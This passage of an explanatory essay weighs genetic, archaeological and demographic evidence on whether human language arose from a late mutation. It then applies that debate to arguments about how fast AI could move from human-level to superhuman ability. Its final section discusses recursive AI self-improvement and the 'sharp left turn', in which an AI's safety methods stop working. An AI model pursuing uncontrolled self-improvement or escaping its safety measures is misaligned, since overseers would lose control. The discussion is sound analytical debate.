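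They then calculated a polygenic score for each child, which adds up the small effects of many DNA variants:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + …

Here *x* is how many copies of a given allele the child has (0, 1 or 2), and *w* is the allele's estimated effect. The estimates came from an earlier study of cognitive performance in about 250,000 people, because no study of language has been nearly as large.

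Casten and colleagues' new step was to split the score by the evolutionary age of the surrounding DNA. They used five categories covering about 65 million years, from DNA that has stayed the same across primates to stretches that distinguish modern humans from Neanderthals. They tested whether each category's part of the score predicted language better than both the rest of the genome and control regions of similar size, position and composition.

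The category that stood out was human ancestor quickly evolved regions (HAQERs), short stretches of mostly regulatory DNA that changed unusually fast after the human line split from that of chimpanzees but before it split from that of Neanderthals. They make up less than 0.1% of the genome. A child whose HAQER score was one standard deviation higher did about 0.18 standard deviations better on general language ability (p = 0.00012). The difference for nonverbal IQ was 0.06, which could easily be chance. Human accelerated regions (HARs) showed no association with language.

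### What "about 200 times" measures

A press release from the University of Iowa (2026) puts the effect of HAQERs on language at roughly 200 times that of any other region of the genome. The actual figure is 188, and it compares averages per variant:

- About 300,000 variants outside HAQERs together accounted for 3.7% of the differences in children's general language ability.
- Adding 1,763 variants in HAQERs raised the total to 7.7%, a gain of 4 percentage points.
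- Dividing 4 by 1,763, and 3.7 by 300,000, gives a ratio of roughly 184, or 188 with unrounded figures.

HAQERs as a whole therefore predicted about as much as the rest of the genome, not 200 times as much. No single variant had a large effect, and the whole score explained less than 8% of the differences.

The ratio is also very uncertain. With 350 children, the true gain from HAQERs could plausibly be about 1 to 8 percentage points, and that range alone would put the ratio between about 50 and 370. The most striking of several categories in a small sample will also usually look less impressive in a larger one.

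Casten and colleagues also looked at larger studies, with more than 100,000 people in all. Among 84,433 people in the UK Biobank, a HAQER score based on reading ability predicted memory for spoken numbers (p = 0.002), but it accounted for only about 0.01% of the differences between people. Among 5,625 American children, the association with remembering spoken words was barely significant (p = 0.048). In SPARK, a study of families affected by autism, people with higher scores were more likely to be able to speak in short phrases or sentences (p = 0.008 among 29,266 people).

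Casten and colleagues attribute the smaller effects to cruder tests, which is probably partly right, because remembering a string of numbers is a poor measure of language. The effects are in the same direction. The claim that HAQERs affect language but not other abilities is less certain. In the UK Biobank, the score did not significantly predict performance on a nonverbal puzzle test, but only 26,051 people took it, too few to rule out an effect as large as the one on memory.

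### Why differences today are indirect evidence about origins

The fast changes that created HAQERs happened before the split from Neanderthals, but the scores mostly do not measure those changes. A score can include only variants that still differ between people, and many of these may have arisen much later within the old regions. The results suggest that HAQERs affect language now, but do not show that they evolved for that purpose. Mark Pagel, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Reading, makes this objection in Scientific American's *How did humans evolve language?* He points out that HAQERs evolved while the brain was expanding rapidly, so they may have spread because they promoted brain growth.

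Casten and colleagues came closer to testing the original changes when they looked in more than 2,000 people from SPARK for rare mutations in and around HAQERs that had turned a human DNA letter back into the ancestral one. People with more of these reversals were more likely to have a language disorder (p = 0.00065) and to have started talking late, but they were no more likely to have intellectual disability or to have started walking late. This fits the idea that some of the old changes helped language, although the evidence concerns many small effects in families affected by autism.

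The comparison with archaic humans deserves much less weight. Eight Neanderthals and two Denisovans had HAQER scores 0.91 standard deviations above the average on the researchers' scale, which Casten and colleagues regard as consistent with complex language in both groups. But polygenic scores often fail to transfer even between living populations. The same method puts the archaic groups three standard deviations below average on the rest of the cognitive score, which isn't a credible measure of their intelligence.

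HAQERs also do not look like the site of a recent sweep. The scores of 3,244 people who lived in western Eurasia between about 18,800 and 150 years ago show no trend over time, and an unusually large share of the variants in HAQERs have intermediate frequencies. Casten and colleagues think that selection has kept both versions of many variants in the population because the alleles that help language also produce larger heads and more difficult births. A high mutation rate might explain some of this pattern. Either way, language ability in living people seems to depend partly on many alleles that have never reached fixation, unlike a single genetic change that everyone acquired.

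### The "genetic toolbox" of Neanderthals and Denisovans

Two months before Casten and colleagues published their results, a news story credited both archaic groups with the genes for language. IFLScience published *Neanderthals And Denisovans Appear To Have Had The "Genetic Toolbox" For Language* (2026) on 19 February. The story almost certainly describes *Natural selection and language genes in humans*, a study by Rob DeSalle, Guilherme Lepski and colleagues that had appeared two days earlier. DeSalle had also worked on the argument that dates language by the deepest split among living people.

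DeSalle and colleagues collected lists of candidate language genes from 33 earlier publications and chose more than 100 genes to test. They compared the protein-coding DNA of these genes in 34 other primate species, modern humans, Neanderthals and Denisovans, and also tested a set of control genes. They looked for branches of the family tree where the balance between protein-altering and silent mutations shifted. They found a burst of such shifts on the branch leading to the common ancestor of all three human groups and further bursts in Neanderthals and in Denisovans, but little or nothing on the branch leading to *Homo sapiens*. Microcephalin was among the 21 genes that one of the tests picked out.

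The first burst fits an early origin for much of the biology behind language. But one of the tests detects both weaker and stronger selection, and a gene under weaker selection may just be accumulating harmless changes. The researchers' wording reflects this. A summary they posted with their data in 2025 describes a burst of "increased" selection effects, while the published abstract calls them "altered".

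The result for the separate human branches is harder to accept. Taken at face value, it implies that Neanderthals and Denisovans kept evolving for language after our own ancestors had stopped. A commenter quoted in the Language Hat blog post *Natural Selection and Language Genes* called this the study's weirdest conclusion. The result may instead be due to how short these branches are. Kuhlwilm and Boeckx found only 42 fixed amino-acid changes in all the genes they could compare, so a test of about 100 genes has almost nothing to detect on the modern human branch. On the archaic branches, a few errors in reading damaged ancient DNA could look like a burst of evolution. The analysis also leaves out regulatory DNA, where much of the important change may have happened.

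### How much room remains for a late mutation

Several independent findings point to older changes. Ancient DNA puts the FOXP2 and KIAA0319 changes before the split from Neanderthals, and the rapid evolution of HAQERs happened before it too. Together, these findings make it likely that much of the genetic basis of language was in place half a million years ago or more, in many small pieces, although none of them shows that the common ancestor could talk. This fits the mathematical model in which several medium-sized steps are more likely than one large one.

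Kuhlwilm and Boeckx think the later changes also worked as a network in which no single change was decisive. In their view, a person with an ancestral allele at one of these sites is not "partially modern". This is a hypothesis, but the people with the ancestral TKTL1 fit it well.

One late change may still have completed the system. Studies of differences between people, including the one by Casten and colleagues, could not detect a change that everyone shares. The catalogues are also incomplete. Kuhlwilm and Boeckx could examine only about 1.8 billion of the genome's roughly 3 billion letters, and they left out duplications, deletions and other large rearrangements. Some older duplications affect brain growth, so leaving out such changes is a serious gap.

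But most changes on the lists are probably too old to help the hypothesis. They could have arisen at any time after the split from Neanderthals, which most recent estimates put at least 500,000 years ago. If the deepest split among living people was 240,000–310,000 years ago, every allele that all of them inherited from their shared ancestors arose before then, too early to fall within the last 200,000 years. If the split was only 115,000–135,000 years ago, a suitable allele could have arisen between 200,000 years ago and the split, a period of about 65,000–85,000 years, and would not have had to spread between populations later.

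Supporters of a late mutation would have to find an allele from that gap that everyone has, that spread quickly, and that affects language when researchers reverse it in human cells or find it missing in a patient. NOVA1 comes closest, but it appears to have started too early and spread slowly.

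## Culture and population size as rival causes

Ornaments, engravings and finely made tools appeared in some regions, often vanished again, and became common only much later. A late mutation for language would explain the delay. If people could already talk as we do well over 100,000 years ago, the delay needs another explanation, and the usual candidates are culture and the number of people who shared it.

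### The sapient paradox

In *Commodification and Institution in Group-Oriented and Individualizing Societies* (2001), the archaeologist Colin Renfrew described an even longer delay, which he called the sapient paradox. Human bodies and brains reached their present form at least 40,000 years ago. Yet temples, cities, writing and most of the other achievements that set people apart from animals date from the last six or seven thousand years. Renfrew used to suggest in lectures that little of interest happened in the first 30,000 years after people reached Europe, but he admitted that specialists had rightly called this an exaggeration, given the cave paintings of France and Spain.

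Renfrew thought people had to settle down first. Those who stay in one place can store food, build lasting houses and leave them to their children, and he argued that ideas such as property and measurable value grew out of this way of life. He thought settling mattered more than farming. People in western Asia began to settle before they domesticated plants and animals, and some hunter-gatherers in north-western America had enough wild food to settle and build complex societies without farms.

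Part of the contrast may come from what survives. Stibbard-Hawkes suggests that present-day foragers own few things because they often move camp. People who stopped moving would have left far more for archaeologists to find, even if they thought and talked as before. Renfrew's explanation also doesn't show why nobody settled earlier, although the warmer climate after about 12,000 years ago probably made settling easier.

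Renfrew's most useful evidence in *Becoming Human* (2006) is that farming later began separately in western Asia, northern China, southern China and Central America, and that cities then arose independently in several regions. Some of these populations had been out of contact for many thousands of years, so one new mutation could hardly have set off all these changes. This shows that human capability can rise enormously within a few thousand years without a new allele that everyone shares, though it does not show that earlier changes were cultural too.

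### Henrich's model of learning

Culture can also stall or go backwards. Henrich (2004) used a mathematical model in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* to explain how this might depend on how many people learn from one another.

Suppose that *N* people make fishing nets, with varying skill, and every learner tries to copy the best netmaker. Most learners do worse than the person they copy, but a lucky mistake or a successful experiment makes a few of them better. The most common result falls short of the best netmaker's skill by an amount α. A second quantity, β, measures how widely the learners' results vary. For the distribution that Henrich chose, two things follow:

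- The best of *N* people is, on average, β ln *N* more skilled than the group as a whole.
- The average learner falls short of the best person by α − βε, where ε is about 0.577. This is less than α because a few very good results pull the average up.

Subtracting the second amount from the first gives the change in average skill from one round of learning to the next:

Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln *N*)

Skill accumulates only if this is positive, which requires

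*N* > exp(α/β − ε)

The threshold is about 600 learners for a skill with α/β = 7 and about 4,500 for a harder skill with α/β = 9, so a modest increase in difficulty requires more than seven times as many people. The formula also implies that varied mistakes help. If all learners went wrong in the same way, β would be small and there would be few lucky improvements to copy.

If β is 1 and the number of learners falls from 5,000 to 1,000, the average for the easier skill still rises, but by 0.5 per round instead of 2.1. The average for the harder skill, which had been rising by 0.1 per round, falls by 1.5. The same people can therefore get better at one craft while they lose another, with no change in their intelligence.

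### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old, and 15 for every one in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools, meanwhile, improved slightly, as the model predicts for easier skills.

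Henrich calculated from an estimated population of 4,000 that about 800 adults of one sex were likely to be learning a given craft, which is between the two thresholds of 600 and 4,500. However, the values of 7 and 9 are only illustrations, because Henrich had no measurements of α and β for any Tasmanian skill.

Some archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up certain tools because they no longer needed them. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, kept sewn clothing, nets, barbed spears and bone-tipped arrows. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in touch with people further north. Henrich also cites a comparison of the food-getting tools of 23 foraging groups, in which the Tasmanians tied for last place with the Tiwi, who lived on two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland. This fits the model, but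 two isolated populations are a small sample. Archaeologists also dispute one of the best-known Tasmanian losses, fishing, because the fish bones at Rocky Cape may have come from seals' stomachs.

Another problem is that the model lets every learner find and copy the most skilled person in the whole population. If learners can choose only among 150 people they know, the formula should contain roughly ln 150, regardless of the total population. Most skills would then decline everywhere. The total population matters only if good techniques spread between groups.

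### Powell's simulation and the regional dates

Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009), in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, simulated a population divided into many small groups linked by migration. The simulated people learned from their parents and from skilled adults. The researchers ran each simulation for 100 generations and averaged the results of 100 runs.

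Once there were about 50 groups, adding more made little difference. Average skill depended on how densely the groups were spaced and how far people moved between them, because newcomers gave each group a wider range of skill to learn from. When one half of the simulated world had ten times as many groups as the other, average skill stayed higher in the denser half for the whole run, even though people could cross the boundary. Modern behaviour could therefore have developed in one region long before it did in neighbouring regions, even if people in all of them had the same abilities.

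Powell and colleagues then tried to predict when this should have happened. They took population estimates from the mitochondrial DNA of living people and assumed that Europe had just reached the critical density 45,000 years ago, when modern behaviour appeared there. Europe's effective population was then about 2,900, or one person per 3,000 square kilometres. They worked out when other regions reached the same density.

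| Region | Critical density reached (years ago) | Modern behaviour in the record, as the researchers dated it (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45,000 (assumed) | 45,000 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 101,000 | 90,000–70,000, possibly earlier |
| Middle East and North Africa | 40,000 | Roughly the same |
| Southern Asia | 52,000 | 30,000 |
| Northern and central Asia | 40,000 | 22,000 |

Two of the four predictions are reasonably close, and the other two are about 20,000 years too early. The researchers suggest that their genetic method overestimated the Asian populations, or that people in southern Asia did not move around enough to share skills. The African match is also weaker now, because the Moroccan shell beads are at least 142,000 years old.

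The critical density is very uncertain because the plausible range for Europe's effective population ran from about 280 to 16,000. The DNA also showed no fall in Africa's population between 70,000 and 40,000 years ago, when many of the new behaviours disappeared. A harsher climate may have scattered people in ways that mitochondrial DNA does not reveal, but this is an explanation after the fact. The simulation therefore supports population density as a possible cause of the uneven record more than as the actual cause.

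According to Stone Pages (2009), a digest of archaeological news, the researchers accepted that a change in the brain might have started modern behaviour, but said that no "magic spark" was necessary.

### Whether larger populations have more complex tools

Most studies have not found that recent foragers with larger populations usually have more complex tools, as they should if population size matters this much. *Expanding the causal menu* (Planer and Pain 2024) cites a review by Mark Collard and colleagues in which more than two-thirds of the tests failed to support the population hypothesis. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicted the complexity of tools better than population size did. Where a failed hunt may mean starvation, people have good reason to make specialised, reliable weapons. This risk also changes with the climate, so it too could explain why innovations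 appeared and disappeared.

The evidence is mixed. In a 2010 study of island societies in Oceania, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complicated ones.

Defenders of the population hypothesis can also object that the negative studies measured the wrong population. In Henrich's model, *N* is the number of people who learn from one another, which may be far larger than the group an anthropologist counts. For example, a band of 30 that often meets its neighbours may draw on the skills of a thousand people. The objection is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because defenders can always suppose that a small group with complex tools had many contacts.

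Planer and Pain also point out that the studies of risk mostly compare groups living in different places, whereas the population models mostly describe change over time. Population growth might have transformed African toolmaking 100,000 years ago even if climate explains most of the differences between recent foragers. Showing that it did would require an estimate of how many people were in contact at the time, and genetic estimates of effective population size are a poor substitute.

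### Genetic changes that follow cultural ones

Henrich's model and Powell's simulation leave genes out of the explanation. In *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* (2013), Simon Fisher, a geneticist who helped discover FOXP2, and the science writer Matt Ridley kept genes in but asked whether the genetic changes came before or after the cultural ones.

Milk is the clearest case in which culture came first. Like other mammals, most people make less lactase, the enzyme that digests the sugar in milk, after early childhood. Some people carry a change in regulatory DNA that keeps the lactase gene active for life. An adult who never drinks milk gains nothing from it. But people in Europe and western Asia had been milking animals for thousands of years before the allele became common there, and herders in East Africa acquired different mutations with the same effect. Dairying had made these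 alleles useful. (It may not have been enough by itself. The European allele stayed rare for so long that some researchers think famine or disease later made undigested lactose more dangerous.)

Europeans were dairy farming before the mutation that lets adults digest milk became common. A geneticist who knew nothing of the archaeology would find a strong recent sweep near the lactase gene and might conclude that the mutation had led to dairy farming. A sweep in a gene that affects speech could be misread in the same way, because language may have come first and caused the sweep, even if the allele then improved language.

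Researchers call this two-way influence gene–culture coevolution. Steele and Shennan (2009), in *Introduction*, note that changes in cultural traits can alter the selection acting on genes. Coevolution also qualifies Renfrew's claim that genetic change has mattered little since people left Africa. *Darwin in Mind*, a critique of evolutionary psychology, explains that newer genetic evidence has challenged the idea that human genes evolve too slowly to have adapted over the last 50,000 years.

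Language differs from dairying in two ways. First, archaeologists can date dairying from animal bones and traces of milk fat in pots, so they can check that it came before the allele, but they have no comparable evidence for when people began to speak in sentences. Second, culture cannot have come first at every stage, because natural selection can favour children who learn a language easily only if people can already learn some kind of language. Fisher and Ridley's suggestion therefore works better for later improvements in language ability than for the first step.

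### A small genetic change in a growing population

Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities. But he explains that α and β depend on both learners' minds and the difficulty of the task, so one can use his formula to ask what a genetic change would do.

If 3,000 people learned from one another a skill with α = 9 and β = 1, they would be below the threshold of about 4,500, and average skill would fall by 0.4 per round. If an allele then spread that made people slightly better at copying, perhaps because they could follow spoken instructions more easily, and α dropped by less than 6%, to 8.5, the threshold would fall to about 2,800 and average skill would rise by 0.1 per round. Growth from 3,000 to 5,000 learners would have much the same effect without any mutation.

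The two causes can also act at very different times. If only 2,000 people had been in contact when the allele spread, skill would still have declined, though more slowly, and archaeologists would see no improvement. If the number of people in contact then passed 2,800 perhaps 100,000 years later, skills would begin to accumulate. Archaeologists would see a change in behaviour at the time the population grew, long after the spread of the allele that helped make the change possible. Klein infers from a sudden change in behaviour that a mutation occurred at about the same time. In this case he would be wrong about the timing, even though a mutation was one of the causes.

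But a better copier would not always bring a population closer to the threshold. An allele that made learners more accurate might also make their results more alike, and if it reduced α and β by the same proportion, the threshold would not move. Crossing the threshold would not by itself produce a sudden leap either, because skill grows very slowly just above it. Feedback could speed up that growth, because better tools can feed more people, which gives learners more people to copy. Powell and colleagues expect such feedback but did not include it in their simulations.

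Culture can also lower α. Sterelny and Hiscock (2025), in *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity?*, describe how shaping a stone core in advance let toolmakers correct mistakes that were hard to repair with earlier methods. This probably made it easier to learn to make good tools, which is what a lower α means in Henrich's model. They also point out that names, stories and styles of dress help people keep track of larger social networks than they could by memory alone, which would raise *N*. They conclude that what people did depended less and less on their innate abilities, and that no feature of behavioural modernity clearly depends on a particular evolved change in the mind.

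In a passage that Planer and Pain quote, Sterelny argued that a genetic change that was necessary but not sufficient would be of little interest, because attention would shift to whatever else was needed. Planer and Pain reply that "necessary" can mean two things. A match needs oxygen to light, but the oxygen was already there, and only the striking was new. Innate ability may likewise have been present throughout while populations grew and shrank, or it may also have changed during the period, which would make it one of the causes that made a difference. They regard this as an open question. Either way, a mutation could only have made innovations possible or easier to keep, since it would not explain why they came and went.

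## From human evolution to sudden progress in AI

Some people who forecast AI progress treat human evolution as a precedent. They disagree about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and one argument that it will be fast has four steps:

1. Humans differ little from chimpanzees in their biology.
2. Humans can do enormously more than chimpanzees.
3. A small change in the design of a mind can therefore produce a huge jump in capability.
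4. AI developers may come across a change like that.

The first two steps are roughly true, but both need qualifying. A difference of 1.23% in a genome of about three billion letters comes to some 37 million letters, which is small only as a percentage. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* gives the usual evidence for the second step, which is that evolution turned apes no more capable than chimpanzees into people with language, art and science in a geologically short time. But this compares two living species and skips the extinct ones in between. *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals made tools that no chimpanzee makes, and if they had survived, the gap would look more like a series of smaller steps. Much of the human lead also comes from knowledge that societies have built up over centuries, without which even the cleverest person could not get to the Moon.

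### What a late mutation would add

The late-mutation hypothesis would strengthen the third step. If one mutation had given people language, and everything else had soon followed, the change in design would have been about as small as possible. That would answer the objection that 37 million letters and about six million years left room for a great deal of redesign.

The genetic evidence does not provide such a case. Retesting did not find the supposed recent sweep at FOXP2, and the HAQERs, which seem to affect language in many small ways, changed rapidly before the split from Neanderthals.

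But the argument does not need a late mutation. Animals had brains for hundreds of millions of years before the human line split from the chimpanzee line, so even thousands of mutations since then would be a short final stage of a very long process. This weaker version still suggests that a modest amount of further design can add a lot of capability. It gives much less reason to expect a discontinuity (a jump well above the previous trend), because thousands of small improvements could also add up to fast but steady progress.

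### Growing brains and rising returns

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a detailed case of this weaker kind in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asks what happens when an AI uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, and compares this to a nuclear reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces fewer than one new neutron on average and grows if it produces more than one. In the first reactor, in 1942, the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. The physicists had reached that average by adding more of the same uranium bricks, so a process can change its behaviour completely without any new ingredient.

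Whether an AI's self-improvement would grow or die out depends on how hard each further improvement is. Yudkowsky looks to human evolution for evidence. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, and the body could use the saved energy for its immune system. Yet brains on the human line grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He concludes that improvements in how brains processed information made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, people may use so much more light that they spend more on it in total.

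The reasoning shows only the direction of the effect, and Yudkowsky himself says we can learn very little from it about the size of the returns. Richer food is another possible explanation for the growth in brain size, since it could have supported larger brains even if they worked no better than before. Brains also did not keep growing. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and Yudkowsky infers from this that there has been no strong selection for larger brains recently. His evidence therefore concerns the last few million years more than the last 200,000, when a late mutation would have had to act.

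Yudkowsky also considers timing. On his rough figures, 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the one before, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. But nobody can measure how much intelligence increased in either interval. He admits that he is not being fully rigorous when he says that brain sizes, tools and campfires look like steady or slightly accelerating progress.

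Yudkowsky uses the mathematics of fixation to argue against the possibility that improvements to brains got harder but natural selection made up for it by acting more strongly on brains. On the textbook rule he uses, an allele with a selection coefficient of 0.03 has a 6% chance of reaching fixation and needs about 875 generations to do so in a population of half a million. If later mutations had been only a hundredth as useful, each would have had a 0.06% chance and needed about 87,500 generations, or some 2.5 million years, so brains would practically have stopped evolving.

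This sets a lower limit on surviving children, not on intelligence. People who were only slightly cleverer than their rivals might have had many more children, for example if everyone wanted the cleverest mate. Yudkowsky concedes that such competition would make the gains in intelligence smaller than the formula suggests.

His account also fits a long series of mutations better than a single one. An allele that is useful only alongside another cannot spread until the other is common, so natural selection has to build complicated systems in layers. He thinks this is why human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains.

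Yudkowsky extends the argument from brains to AI by assuming that engineers will find each stage at least as easy as natural selection did, since they can plan ahead. He compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake that is mostly chimpanzee. If engineers took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another 90 to reach the human level.

AI, however, has not gained abilities in the order that humans did. Language models could write fluent prose before robots could handle everyday objects reliably, whereas our ancestors had skilful hands long before they had grammar. Since language did not come last in AI, as it did in human evolution, there is little reason to expect a sudden rise in capability at the same point.

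### What natural selection favoured

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts that the human jump was abrupt but explains it differently. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he points out that a chimpanzee's survival depends very little on inventing technology, doing science or building up culture. Natural selection therefore hardly acted on these abilities, so it would not be surprising if a simple change made chimpanzees much better at them.

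Dog breeding is a useful comparison. If breeders select only for speed, the dogs will gradually get faster, but their sense of smell may barely change. If the breeders then start to select for smell, it may improve greatly within a few generations. The rapid improvement would show that the breeders had neglected smell, not that a sense of smell can only improve suddenly.

Natural selection also doesn't favor traits for their future benefits. Knowledge passed down the generations is immensely valuable to a group in the long run, but the individual who passes it on may gain almost nothing. Developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage, so if a simple change would make today's AI much more useful, somebody has a reason to look for it now. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly steadily, and adds that before anybody builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably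 build a slightly worse one.

His "slow" takeoff is one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. That would still be very fast by ordinary standards, since doubling takes about 23 years at 3% annual growth.

The reply weakens the third step without refuting it. It explains why evolution might have missed a simple and powerful change for so long, but it also allows that such changes exist. Whether AI progress is sudden then depends on whether developers will find these changes early, while they still make only a small difference.

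### Ngo's two questions

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo breaks Christiano's reply into two questions: whether there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. He puts the chance that the answer is yes at 50% for the first and 30% for the second, and stresses how rough these figures are.

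On the first question, he considers three reasons why chimpanzees lack advanced cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching:

| Possible main reason | Ngo's probability |
|---|---|
| The skills are not very useful without better general and social abilities | 40% |
| The skills would be useful, but natural selection does not directly favour them | 45% |
| The skills are too complex to evolve without those other abilities | 15% |

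Ngo supports the first reason with work on how reliably animals copy one another. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through an average of ten people before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through 20, and at 99% through 100. A steady improvement in copying can therefore make culture suddenly far more valuable. Henrich's threshold for the number of learners has a similar effect. If this is the main reason, a smooth change in ability produced an abrupt change in results, and Christiano's explanation is unnecessary.

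Christiano's argument depends on the second reason. A speaker gains nothing without a listener, and a listener may be deceived, so it is hard for natural selection to favour the first steps towards language. De Boer and colleagues' calculation supports this, because it shows that an allele that helps only when other people carry it rarely reaches fixation. Ngo replies that animals have evolved many kinds of helpful behaviour despite the same difficulty, often by starting within families. He asks why early culture did not start in the same way if it would have been even more useful.

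The third reason is the closest to what geneticists have found so far. Language seems to depend on many old genetic changes, each with a slight effect, which suggests that a lot had to be in place first. This need not favour a slow takeoff, because, as Ngo points out, developers might be able to add an important skill quickly once AI systems have the necessary background abilities.

The second question matters more, because a yes to the first would support both sides. It would mean that evolution had missed something, as Christiano believes, but also that a simple change can have an enormous effect, which is the third step of the argument for a fast takeoff.

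Ngo doubts that developers are so much better than evolution. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also choose a goal and a training method rather than designing a modern network in detail, and training adjusts the network in ways that nobody fully understands. If they train for whatever is easiest to measure and hope that broader abilities follow, they may resemble natural selection more than Christiano assumes.

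This objection only partly succeeds. Christiano's argument requires developers to keep choosing the more useful system, but not to be brilliant. Natural selection did not keep choosing what was more useful for science or technology. People can also do the parts of a job that an AI cannot, as Ngo acknowledges in a footnote, so a flawed system may still be very valuable, whereas an ape with partial language would have no such help.

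But an oversight could matter greatly if computing power keeps growing in the meantime. According to Ngo, if new ideas and computing power can replace each other, steady growth in computing power will smooth out the effect of irregular discoveries. If each makes the other more valuable, an idea that arrives late will produce a bigger jump than it would have earlier. He guessed that AI had moved towards the second situation, and later experiments on language models support his guess.

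### Culture as the cause of the jump

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, rejects the comparison altogether. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump came from culture and not from some small change to the brain. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general and the methods that kept it safe stop working.)

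Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, while its genes pass to the next generation. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments per second. Over a 20-year generation, that comes to about 1.2 billion adjustments, compared with a single round of natural selection. If people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture would advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Brains could therefore have improved smoothly all along, with the leap in capability coming when people began to pass on more of what they learned.

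Ordinary AI training does not waste learning on that scale. Developers put most of their computing power into one large system, rather than training a billion separate systems, deleting them all and then slightly adjusting the design. They also train it on text that records much of what earlier generations learned, so the system starts with the benefit of culture. In Pope's view, AI training therefore does not lose a huge amount of learning that a small change could recover.

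The figure of 100,000 is only an illustration, because one adjustment in a brain and one round of natural selection are not comparable units. A more serious problem is that chimpanzees also learn all their lives and live in groups, yet accumulate very little culture. Something about the learners must have changed before culture could grow quickly. A fairly small genetic change might have been the trigger, even if culture produced most of the later gains in capability.

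Pope's account therefore does not rule out a small cause with a large effect, but it does explain what made the effect large. The same question is the right one to ask about AI. One possible untapped source of a large effect is what AI systems learn on the job. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training loses what it works out during a task unless somebody saves it. If millions of copies could pool what they learned, the change would resemble the beginning of culture more than ordinary training does. Whether it came suddenly would depend on how well the first crude versions worked.

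Yudkowsky considered a similar objection in 2013, that if the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold, people have already crossed it, and AI cannot gain by crossing it again. He answered that people may have only just crossed it, since they pass on skills slowly through speech and writing, while an AI could copy a whole skill exactly. He then raised a counterargument, that going from no accumulation to a little may matter far more than going from a little to nearly perfect. He left the question open, and human history cannot settle it because no society has ever been able to copy skills exactly.

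### Old and new designs compared

Unlike students of human evolution, AI researchers can rebuild old designs and test them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, so that developers in 2023 would need only 1/22,000 as much computation as in 2012 to reach the same performance.

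The researchers first changed one component of a small modern model at a time. Most of the newer components improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, all the tested changes made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The transformer, which dates from 2017, can relate all the pieces of a text to one another directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly low level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, while most other improvements helped about equally at every scale.

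Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the amount of compute in use in 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other changes they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

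The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Two changes account for 88% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been more punctuated than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture.

This supports the third step better than anything in human genetics does. A compact change to a network's design made an enormous difference, but the benefit came gradually. Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one in a small experiment, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Developers who adopt it early and then increase their compute 100,000-fold over several years will see the advantage climb steadily to 64-fold, while developers who already have that much compute when they discover it will gain all of it at once.

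The transformer was closer to the first case, since researchers found it before the largest increases in compute. A similar discovery now could be closer to the second. Developers might also overlook a powerful change for years, as Ngo suspected, even though they are all looking for useful systems. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a design that excels at large scale may look unremarkable, or even worse than existing designs, in a small test.

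The exact figures are uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the 352-fold gain depends on extending a trend very far. A slight error in the LSTM's trend would change it a lot. The total is also about 6.5 times smaller than the earlier 22,000-fold estimate. Better training data or many small improvements that the researchers did not test might explain the gap. Their analysis stops at 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this later change improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.

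### Rapid progress without a jump

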